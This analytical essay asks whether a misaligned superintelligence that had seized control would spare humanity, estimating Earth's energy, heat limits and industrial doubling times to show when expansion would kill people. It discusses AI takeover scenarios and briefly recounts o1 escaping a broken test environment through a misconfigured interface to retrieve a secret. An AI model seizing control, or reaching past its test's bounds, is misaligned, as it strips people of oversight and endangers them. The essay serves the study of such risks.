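# Earth as an AI's only industrial base: what sparing humanity would cost in the first years of expansion

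## The argument that sparing humanity is cheap, and the reply that the AI starts on Earth

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, including engineering and strategy. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. People have argued for years about what a misaligned superintelligence would do with humanity after taking control of the world, mostly in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong, drawing on a few physics papers for support.

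Some people expect the AI to kill everyone simply because people are using matter and energy it could use. Others point out that this matter and energy is very little compared with what the AI will eventually own, and conclude that even a weak reason to keep people alive might be enough. One reply is that the AI starts on Earth, and in its first years Earth is nearly all it has.

### How cheap is cheap?

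The best-known number in the dispute is the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. Sunlight spreads out evenly, so at Earth's distance *d* it passes through a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share is therefore *R*²/4*d*², which gives this number when *R* is 6.4 million metres and *d* is 150 billion metres.

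An AI with enough industry might build a solar swarm (or Dyson swarm), a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its output. A complete swarm would block Earth's sunlight, and the planet would freeze. The AI could prevent this by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth, which would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth became well known in this debate through Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), who thinks its small size would not save humanity. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* was his answer to enthusiasts for rapid AI development who held that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky accepts the figure and applies it to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion.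 The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss the money, but he still won't send it to a stranger who asks. If he did spend $77 on something, it would be because he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would explain very little.

People could earn the $77 through trade only if they turned their sunlight into something the AI values more than what it could make from the same sunlight itself, and it is hard to see why they would be able to. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky objects that this result assumes both parties go on existing. It does not show that what the weaker party produces is worth more than the land and sunlight it lives on. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work no longer covered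 the cost of their hay.

Even if sparing humanity takes few resources, an AI needs some wish to do it, and the serious version of the argument assumes it has one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put forward this version in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and argued that with so little to gain, even a very weak attitude toward people would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's present income is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting landscapes, honouring gods most of their members don't believe in, and other causes that a strict maximiser of resources would not support. An AI produced by a messy training process might have a few such causes of its own, and the survival of the species that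 built it is a fairly natural candidate.

Soares is much less hopeful that an AI would want to spare humanity. He thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is nearly as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He does think it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans, but he expects this to lead to an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival. This disagreement about AI psychology is deep and unsettled. The reply from timing is interesting partly because it doesn't depend on who is right. It is an objection to the claim that sparing humanity would take few of the AI's resources.

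### The reply

The reply is consistent with every figure above. Roughly as it appeared in a LessWrong comment thread, the argument is that the AI starts on Earth. If it may not take Earth apart for material, it has to send a small probe to another body, such as Mars, build up industry there from almost nothing, and take that body apart instead, which takes longer. Leaving Earth alone therefore restricts the AI heavily in the first few years and the first few doublings of its industry, but only lightly once it has industry around several other stars. Sparing Earth sets the AI back far more than sparing a similar planet halfway across the universe, which it would reach late and could easily do without.

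The growth of an automated industry can be measured in doublings. Its doubling time is the time it needs to double its productive capacity by building more mines, power plants, factories and robots. With a doubling time of one year, capacity grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. The early period is unusual because everything later is built up from a small stock of machines in one place. The bootstrap phase is the period when almost all of the AI's industry is on Earth, before industry in space outgrows it.

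The two sides measure Earth's sunlight against different totals, one using all the resources the AI will ever hold and the other using those it holds now. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output and about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of the output of a galaxy of a hundred billion Suns. The argument that sparing humanity is cheap relies on these small fractions. The reply is that an AI that has not yet left the planet has no share in the rest of the Sun's output, so the sunlight reaching Earth is all it can collect.

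The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of sunlight an AI would give up by leaving a gap in a swarm for Earth. It doesn't include the matter the AI would give up by leaving the planet intact. Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's mass, which is still small but several thousand times more than its share of the light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so an AI that learned to mine the Sun would have little use for the extra matter in one rocky planet. But an AI that starts on Earth would first have to build the equipment to reach the Sun.

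Neither total is enough by itself to measure the sacrifice. An AI that gives up half its resources in the first year does not lose half of everything it will ever have. But the sacrifice still matters, even if Earth will one day be a negligible share of what the AI holds, because the early resources produce the later ones. A farmer with one sack of seed grain, whose crop doubles every season, is in the same position. If he gives away half the sack, he ends up a season behind.

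The reply is mainly about delay, and Soares had already applied this reasoning to one small part of it. Living things on Earth contain energy, and an AI that burned them as fuel could think, design or build slightly sooner. Soares argued that the head start would let its probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Nick Bostrom had argued earlier and more generally, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that every year of delay in colonizing the universe loses value, and that under plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. He was writing about human colonization, and he concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, since it matters more that colonization happens at all than that it happens soon. That conclusion applies less to an AI that has already secured control, because it has dealt with one of the main threats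 to its expansion and speed counts for more among the things it can still improve.

The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, shines about as brightly as three trillion Suns. By E = mc², that light carries away about 10²² kilograms every second. Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the supercluster radiates the equivalent of Earth's mass in roughly ten minutes. If an AI will one day collect all this light, and sparing Earth makes it start ten minutes late, it loses about as much energy as it could get by converting the entire planet into energy. The argument that sparing humanity is cheap is therefore right that Earth is negligible as a stock of material, and Earth's value to the AI, if it has any, lies in the time it saves.

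*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would probably survive, with meagre resources and no control over the future, if the AIs endorsed human welfare at least slightly. But the argument applies when sparing people would take material and computing power from the AIs, rather than hold back their technology and infrastructure. It places the remaining risk of extinction in the transitional period. A person could therefore accept the argument about the long run and still think the reply that the AI starts on Earth is correct about the first few years.

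### Restraint, delay and four ways to spare people

Restraint is any limit the AI accepts on its use of Earth so that people survive, such as a cap on mining or a region it leaves alone. Delay is how much longer the AI takes to reach a given level of industry because of restraint. If an unrestrained AI would complete its solar swarm in twenty years and a restrained one would take twenty years and a month, the delay is a month, even if the restraint seemed severe in the first year.

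How severe it has to be depends on what counts as sparing people. The discussion runs together at least four outcomes, which people usually rank from cheapest to dearest:

1. The AI keeps people as uploads. An upload is software that runs a scan of a person's brain. The AI then has the whole planet for other purposes.
2. The AI keeps people in shelters, on Earth or in space, where machines provide air, food and warmth. Conditions outside can become as bad as its industry makes them.
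3. The AI keeps Earth habitable. It mines and builds on the planet, but holds the temperature, air and water within limits that people can live with.
4. The AI leaves Earth untouched and does its growing elsewhere.

It is disputed whether the first of these counts as survival, so an optimist and a pessimist can expect the same outcome and disagree only about whether to call it death. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He also does not argue confidently against a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he says this is not what people have in mind when they ask why the AI wouldn't just leave them alone.

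The levels also differ enormously in the resources they require, and a figure for one is easily misapplied to another. The gap in the solar swarm is for the third or fourth level, where people still live under an open sky. Yudkowsky's second, much smaller figure applies to the shelters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is a bare minimum, since it covers the energy in people's food but not the losses in growing it or the power to run the shelters. Even so, a patch of ground and a few thousand gigawatts is far less than a whole planet, and an AI that refused to spare the planet might still grant that much.

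### What the hypothetical assumes

The question of delay can be considered on its own only under fairly strong assumptions. There must be one AI, or a group that acts as one, and it must already have secured control, so that people can neither stop it nor build a rival. It must also want resources without limit and have at most a slight wish to keep people alive.

The first two assumptions exclude several dangers. Soares argues that an AI might also kill people because a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another. Christiano thinks the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster gains very little for a whole society of AIs, but it may win a war for one of them, and then it's worth almost any sacrifice. He considers it possible but less likely that an indifferent AI would kill people incidentally while gathering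 resources. The case of a single secure AI therefore tests only one motive, and even if such an AI would lose little by sparing humanity, the other dangers would remain.

Security also means that an AI in full control doesn't need humanity's help. This rules out a bargain some people have hoped for, in which humanity helps a young AI leave the planet a little sooner and keeps Earth in return. The AI would show restraint only if it wanted to.

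The assumption that the AI would seek unlimited resources is questionable, because an easygoing superintelligence might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI ran off to the woods with a solar panel would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the program that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine that hosted the test, and launched a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret it was supposed to find. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence in solving them, but weaker evidence that it produces an appetite for entire stars, which o1 had no opportunity to show. The reply that the AI starts on Earth depends on that appetite, because an AI that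 is content with a few gigawatts loses nothing by waiting.

The reply also depends on how the AI values time. A patient AI values a resource equally whether it gets it early or late, so a month's delay matters to it only if something is permanently lost by the end of the month. An impatient AI would object to the delay itself, and Christiano lists impatience among the reasons an AI might have for killing people. The patient case is harder for the reply and more instructive, because the whole loss has to come from what the AI can never recover.

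For a patient AI, the reply holds only if restraint on Earth causes a delay that later growth does not make up for, that delay puts galaxies permanently out of reach, and the loss of those galaxies outweighs whatever slight wish the AI has to keep people alive. The first condition depends on facts about Earth, such as how much the planet can supply before its use becomes fatal to the people living on it.

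## What Earth supplies, and at what point using it kills people

An AI that has just taken control inherits an industry that people built for themselves. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply in 2025 was more than 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,300 watts per person. Fossil fuels provided 86% of the total.

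Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is about 6,500 times today's energy use. Energy use would have to double between twelve and thirteen times to match it. The total is Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, multiplied by the average sunlight absorbed, 242 watts per square metre. NASA's *State of CERES* (2026), a review of the satellite instruments that measure Earth's radiation, gives that average for the whole globe, day and night, over the ten years to February 2026. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect the other 30% of the light that arrives.

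### The inventory

Factories, mines, ports and power grids are the most valuable things the AI has at first, because they can make more machines. They are also what people would miss soonest. The grid powers drinking water pumps and refrigerators, and perhaps half of humanity depends on factory-made fertiliser for food. If the AI used all of this to build robots, much of humanity would starve within a year or so, long before industry came near any physical limit. This is the earliest way the AI's industry could kill people, but sparing them soon becomes a small burden, because once industry has doubled six times, everything people use today would be one sixty-fourth of the total.

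Rock is plentiful. *The Physics of Sustainability*, a 2025 paper, notes that the things people have made now outweigh all living things. Each comes to roughly a trillion tonnes, not counting the water in living things. The top kilometre of the land weighs about 400,000 trillion tonnes, most of it oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron, so an industry that started at a trillion tonnes could double in mass more than eighteen times before it had used that much. People need the soil on top and the groundwater just beneath it, but an AI that kept its mines to a tenth of the land would give up only the last three or so of those doublings.

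In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 6.4 × 10²³ joules. This would last a thousand years at today's rate of use, but only two months at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The oceans also contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that a fusion reactor could burn. Nachtrieb and Smith put its energy at 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to supply 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts for four million years. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station, but a superintelligence that could build them would not run short of fuel on Earth.

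Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026), in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints*, describe geothermal heat and tides as minor contributions next to sunlight. Radioactive decay inside the planet releases about twice as much power as people use, but the heat reaches the surface at less than a tenth of a watt per square metre.

With fusion, then, energy and raw material would both last well beyond twelve doublings. The trouble comes from the heat.

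### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as waste heat, whether it first turns a motor or runs a computer. A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to be hotter. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a perfectly radiating surface at absolute temperature *T* emits σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

Earth has to radiate about as much as it absorbs. Setting σ*T*⁴ equal to 242 W/m² gives *T* = 256 K, or −17 °C. The ground is warmer, averaging about 288 K, because greenhouse gases block much of its radiation and most of the heat escapes from colder air higher up.

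Suppose industry adds heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight. This is 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts in all. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature has to rise by a factor of only 1.01^¼, or about 0.25%. At 256 K, that is 0.64 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same percentage to the ground's 288 K, which gives 0.7 °C.

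These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At the same rate, 2.4 watts would warm it by nearly 2 °C, on top of the 1.37 °C of human-caused warming that Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* reports for 2025. Conditions would be harsh, and deadly for many people in hot places, but humanity would survive.

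Industry would reach this point after its energy use doubled about six times, since 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts is 65 times today's use. Waste heat gets little attention today because its effect is tiny. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

For larger amounts, their model gives the warming before feedbacks as *T*₀[(1 + *x*)^¼ − 1], where *T*₀ is 288 K and *x* is the added heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. They also collect several danger points from ecology and climate science. The table shows how much heat it would take to reach each one and how many times today's energy use would have to double to produce that heat.

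| Warming before feedbacks | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Doublings from today | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 6.0 | Nearly 2 °C after feedbacks |
| 6 °C | 9% | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 9.1 | May be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 °C | 18% | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10.2 | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for people |
| 42 °C | 72% | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ W | 12.2 | Oceans may start losing their water to space |
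| 54 °C | 100% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 12.7 | Industry gives off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun |

The table allows too many doublings. If feedbacks stayed as strong as they are now, warming would reach 6 °C between the seventh and eighth doublings and 12 °C between the eighth and ninth. Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at 100 °C, the boiling point of water. That limit shows that growth on Earth must end, but it can't be used to estimate when people would die, because they would die long before the planet got that hot.

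The lower rows also leave out a ceiling on how much heat a wet planet can radiate. Once the air is hot and moist enough, water vapour blocks infrared radiation at every wavelength that matters. Heat then escapes only from the upper air, whose temperature stays about the same however hot the ground becomes. If the planet absorbs more heat than this ceiling allows, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated, which is called a runaway greenhouse. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) puts the ceiling at 282 watts per square metre for clear skies. That is 40 watts per square metre more than Earth absorbs now, and heat from industry would fill the gap in about ten doublings.

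The exact threshold is uncertain. Goldblatt and colleagues modelled a single column of cloudless air, whereas *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) simulated the whole globe with winds and clouds. In that simulation, dry subtropical regions radiate more than 282 watts per square metre and help cool the rest of the planet. The runaway starts when incoming sunlight averages 375 watts per square metre, 10% more than today's 341. Industrial heat starts at the ground, but it escapes to space the same way as heat from sunlight, so 10% is a reasonable guide. At Earth's present reflectivity, that increase equals about 24 watts of added heat per square metre, which industry would reach after between nine and ten doublings. The surface would become dangerous for people well before that, because land in the model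 can reach around 100 °C while the climate is still stable.

An AI running on fusion could therefore double its industry about seven times, to over a hundred times today's energy use, and many people could still live in the open on Earth. Two or three more doublings would make the surface lethal.

The ocean makes this limit less strict for an industry that grows very fast, because these temperatures are the ones the planet would eventually settle at, and water takes a long time to warm. Heating the top hundred metres of the ocean by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules. If industry doubled every three months, all the heat it had released by its tenth doubling would warm that layer by only about 1.5 °C. Two doublings later the warming would be 6 °C, so the delay would give the AI perhaps two or three extra doublings, and only if it then shut down or moved elsewhere. Land stores far less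 heat than the ocean, so the places where people live would have less protection from the warming.

### Why sunlight heats the planet less than fusion

Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. Most of the sunlight that falls on Earth becomes heat anyway, so a solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have been reflected into space.

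Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat from solar panels as (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ) times the power collected, where *A* is the fraction of light Earth reflects and *A*ₛ is the fraction the panel reflects. If *A* is 0.3 and the panel is perfectly black, each watt collected adds 0.3 watts of heat, while each watt from fusion adds 1 watt.

This formula counts all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, but real panels turn only about a quarter of it into electricity. The heat they add depends heavily on the surface they cover. A panel that reflects 5% of the light adds almost no heat when it floats on dark sea. Over desert sand that would have reflected 35%, it adds about 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A fission or fusion plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds still more, at three watts for each watt of electricity.

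An AI that relied on sunlight would be limited by area as well as heat. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres and receives around 250 watts per square metre on average. Panels covering all of it could supply some 5 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 26 times today's energy use, or not quite five doublings. After that the AI would have to spread over the sea or onto land that people farm. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would add 102 watts of heat per square metre, far past the threshold for a runaway greenhouse, and no plant would get any light. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would avoid the area limit, but the energy would add new heat to Earth, as with fusion.

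The AI could also make room for heat from fusion by blocking some sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and shades in space. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would allow 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of fusion with little change in the average temperature, but crops would lose about a tenth of their light. If the AI blocked all sunlight, industry could grow through all twelve or thirteen doublings at today's average temperature, but people would have to grow their food under lamps. The heat limit is therefore less strict for an AI willing to make some effort, although it would also have to spread its factories' heat around the planet, as happens naturally with heat from sunlight.

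### Burning the biosphere and boiling the oceans

Two images come up repeatedly when people discuss how an AI's industry would kill everyone, and both have their numbers somewhat wrong.

Soares has suggested that the AI would burn living things for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though he noted that he hadn't done the calculation for years.

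Biologists estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning plant matter releases roughly 39 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so burning the whole biosphere would release about 2.1 × 10²² joules. That is 42 million joules per square metre of Earth's surface, the equivalent of about two days of sunlight, since Earth absorbs about 21 million joules per square metre each day. Nearly all of the biosphere is on land, where an average square metre holds the equivalent of about seven days of sunlight. Soares's figure is about five times too high for the planet as a whole, fairly close for land, and too low for forests.

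The biosphere stores about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in two days, which is a lot to an AI that can collect only a tiny part of that sunlight. It would cover 35 years of energy use at today's rate, or about half a year after that rate had doubled six times. But the world's coal holds more than 25 times as much energy as the biosphere, and it is easier to use because it lies in thick seams, whereas living matter is wet and scattered. The energy in the bodies of all eight billion people would run today's economy for about two days.

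Soares's argument requires only that living things contain more energy than an AI would spend gathering them, since an indifferent AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun. This is probably true of a forest. But in the early years, a machine cutting down trees could be building solar panels or mining coal instead, and by the time the AI has machines to spare, the biosphere's energy would last it only days or weeks. Christiano made much the same point in his reply to Soares, calling the biosphere's energy a rounding error compared with what the AI would gain by developing as fast as possible and wrecking the human habitat.

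The other image, of boiling oceans, appears in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as one way for industrial expansion to kill people. The oceans weigh about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating a kilogram of seawater to boiling and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 million joules, so boiling away the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. At 10¹⁷ watts, this would take over 1,100 years even if none of the heat escaped into space. To do it in one year, industry would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ watts, nearly a thousand times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Reaching that level would take between 22 and 23 doublings from today.

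Unlimited industrial growth on Earth would eventually boil the oceans, but it would kill people much sooner, so an AI that wanted to spare them would have to hold back well before that point. An industry that released 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat for a year would release enough to warm the top hundred metres of the sea by about 25 °C.

### Extinction as a by-product

The heat limit assumes clean industry, but the AI would inherit industry that emits carbon dioxide. The Energy Institute estimates that the energy sector emitted about 36 billion tonnes of it in 2025. After six doublings on the same mix of fuels, industry would emit about 2,300 billion tonnes a year, nearly as much as people have emitted in total since 1850. The greenhouse effect would then do far more damage than the waste heat, and several doublings earlier. Christiano thinks such by-products of rapid industrialization are a much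 more important and more plausible danger than a solar swarm that blocks out the Sun. The arithmetic supports him on the order of events, since industry on Earth could ruin the climate long before anyone had built a swarm.

People could run out of land even if the climate stayed stable. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which nobody intends to kill humanity. Robots come to dominate the economy, and in more and more regions it pays better to cover farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines than to grow food on it. In some places, pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases. Within a few years after the world gives up agriculture, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects. The story involves many competing robots and companies rather than a single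 AI. It illustrates how this could happen and offers no evidence that it would, though crops and machines would compete for sunlight.

How likely this is depends much more on the AI's motives than on physics. Redwood Research's notes, which describe themselves as low-effort and very speculative, estimate that after an AI takeover, industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and about a 15% chance of killing everyone. According to the notes, the estimates are that low mainly because most such AIs would probably have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Without one, the notes predict that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

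An AI with a slight motive to spare humanity might still not preserve Earth's surface. According to the notes, it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. The shelter can stay at 20 °C when the air outside is at 60 °C by pumping heat out, as a refrigerator does in a hot kitchen.

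## How fast an automated industry could double on Earth

The heat limit allows about seven doublings of today's energy use if people are to keep living in the open. The world economy takes a little over twenty years to double, and at that rate seven doublings would take about a century and a half. An industry that builds its own workers could grow much faster, and published estimates of its doubling time range from about two years down to a few weeks.

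### What sets the doubling time

An industry that reinvests its output grows like money earning compound interest. Its capital stock, *K*, is everything it uses to produce things, including mines, power plants, factories and robots. Each year this capital produces output *Y*, after subtracting the materials and energy it uses up. If the AI turns a share *s* of the output into new capital, and a share δ of the old capital wears out, the growth rate is

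*g* = *sY*/*K* − δ

and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose a group of factories is worth $100 billion and produces $90 billion of goods a year. The AI reinvests 80% of this, or $72 billion, while machines worth $8 billion wear out. The group grows at a rate of $64 billion a year, so *g* is 0.64 and it doubles in 13 months. If the AI reinvested only half the output, *g* would fall to 0.37 and doubling would take about 22 months.

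People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that they invest so little because labour is scarce, and another factory is no use without people to staff it. That reason disappears once factories can make robots that do the work.

The formula leaves out build time. Capital that starts work today came out of the output of some time ago, when the industry was smaller. If the gap is τ years, the growth rate becomes

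*g* = (*sY*/*K*)e^(−*g*τ) − δ.

With a build time of six months, the factories in the example double in 17 months instead of 13. Build time matters more as growth speeds up. If the same factories were ten times as productive, they would double in five weeks without build time and in nearly four months with it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series, Binder shows that once build time is as long as the doubling time, more productive machines speed up growth very little.

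The industry also can't grow faster than its slowest input allows. The fourth part of the series gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so it returns the energy used to make it in ten days. An economy that runs on these panels can grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week, even if everything else is free. By the same method, machine tools, steel and computing hardware each take less than a month to replace what goes into them. Today's solar farms take 1.6 years, so an industry that relied on them could not double in less than 13 months.

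### Estimates from industrial data

The most detailed estimates come from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The first part uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if all its output went back into production, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to solve. He assumes that computers and robots costing $30,000 each replace the workers, and that no other technology improves.

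If labour were free and every plant ran around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, industry would grow at a rate of 0.85 a year and double in about ten months. Paying for robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79. Costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and allowing for build time lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. With no stops at all, the final doubling time would be nine months. The cost of robots matters surprisingly little. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before allowing for mining, energy and build time.

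Binder also gives slower figures for a society that consumes part of its output. An AI with no consumers to satisfy could reinvest nearly all of its output, so the maximum rates are the relevant ones here.

These estimates assume today's production methods, which people chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part, Binder considers what would change if labour were cheap and capital scarce. Offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments would be unnecessary. Machines could be lighter and wear out sooner, because an industry that doubles every year grows a billionfold in the thirty years a durable machine might last. Some old methods would also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots could do the work.

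With these changes, Binder's central estimate is that industry could double every four to eight months, using only methods people have already used. He is confident that offices would be unnecessary, but much less sure how far engineers could cut the weight and lifetime of machines.

### How months could become weeks

To double its industry in less than four months, the AI would need new designs. Binder works one out for electricity in the fourth part. The solar panels are thin plastic films that machines roll out on the ground and staple down, and they only have to last a year. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and power lines carry it up to 1,000 kilometres. In about ten days, such a system would generate as much energy as went into its materials. After allowing for the factories, the time to build them and the transport of materials, Binder finds that the energy supply could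 double in ten days to a month.

This limit applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could plausibly be slower. Part of the energy system is also unproven. One of the battery's catalysts would have to last a year, but engineers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.

An engineer who read the third part suggested another way to speed up growth. Many industrial processes run five times faster if the machines are five times smaller, so a miniature industry could multiply first and build full-sized machines later. He had made a rough estimate that such an industry would double in about five weeks, though he noted that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't scale this way.

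The researcher Carl Shulman reached similar figures by a simpler route. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considered a $50,000 robot that does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year and pays for itself in months. Companies usually spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but if industry has to double in one year, the factory must earn back most of its cost in that year, which makes capital roughly ten times as expensive. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and free expert supervision to cancel out this increase. He concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

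Whether the savings cancel out a tenfold increase is mostly a matter of judgement. Binder's tables account directly for the cost of capital and give a doubling time of about a year with present methods, so Shulman's "months" depend on the improvements arriving. By 2024, the summary of 80,000 Hours' programme *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* described a doubling every few months as possibly conservative.

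*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about the same kind of growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, then to run factories that reproduce without them, and finally to make products with atomic precision. Binder finds that their estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated economy roughly matches his own of about a year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week. Nobody has built a factory that works with atomic precision, and Binder sets the idea aside as speculative.

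One can expect a doubling time of a year or two without expecting superintelligence soon. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically even if they could not improve themselves. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast interview, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expect AI to make the economy double every year or two.

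### Has anything grown this fast?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, collects yearly growth figures for several wartime products. The table shows these figures as doubling times, alongside some slower and faster kinds of growth.

| What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World economy | A little over 20 years |
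| World solar capacity in recent years | About 3 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| US tanks and synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 to 6 months |
| Fastest algae, in good conditions | A few hours |

The wartime figures are weaker evidence than they look. America built tanks quickly by converting car factories and drawing steel, electricity and workers from an existing economy. Its mines and power stations did not have to double every six months, as they would in a self-reproducing industry. That requirement makes solar panels a less favorable precedent for fast doubling, even though they are easy to mass-produce.

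Algae copy everything they need using sunlight, water and air. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so an industry with thousands of kinds of parts might take years to double. Shulman replied that large animals are slow partly because they have to search for food. Farmers have bred chickens that grow very large in six weeks when food is plentiful. People also take years to learn skills that an AI can copy in moments.

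Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why the speed of living things should be an upper limit, since a superintelligence might design something faster. Algae are good evidence that physics allows matter to copy itself in hours. But they don't have to generate electricity or build anything large, so they offer little evidence that an industry of steel and silicon could do the same.

### Robots and factories in 2026

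The world makes few robots that could do a human worker's job. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost zero, and most customers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which have done useful factory work for decades, has been doubling about every eight years.

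No industry today is close to reproducing itself without human labor, though a few plants run without people for limited periods. The Japanese company FANUC has long used robots to make robots, and it can leave parts of its factories unattended for weeks. People built these plants and still maintain them and supply them with parts. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid robot factory in Oregon. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff.

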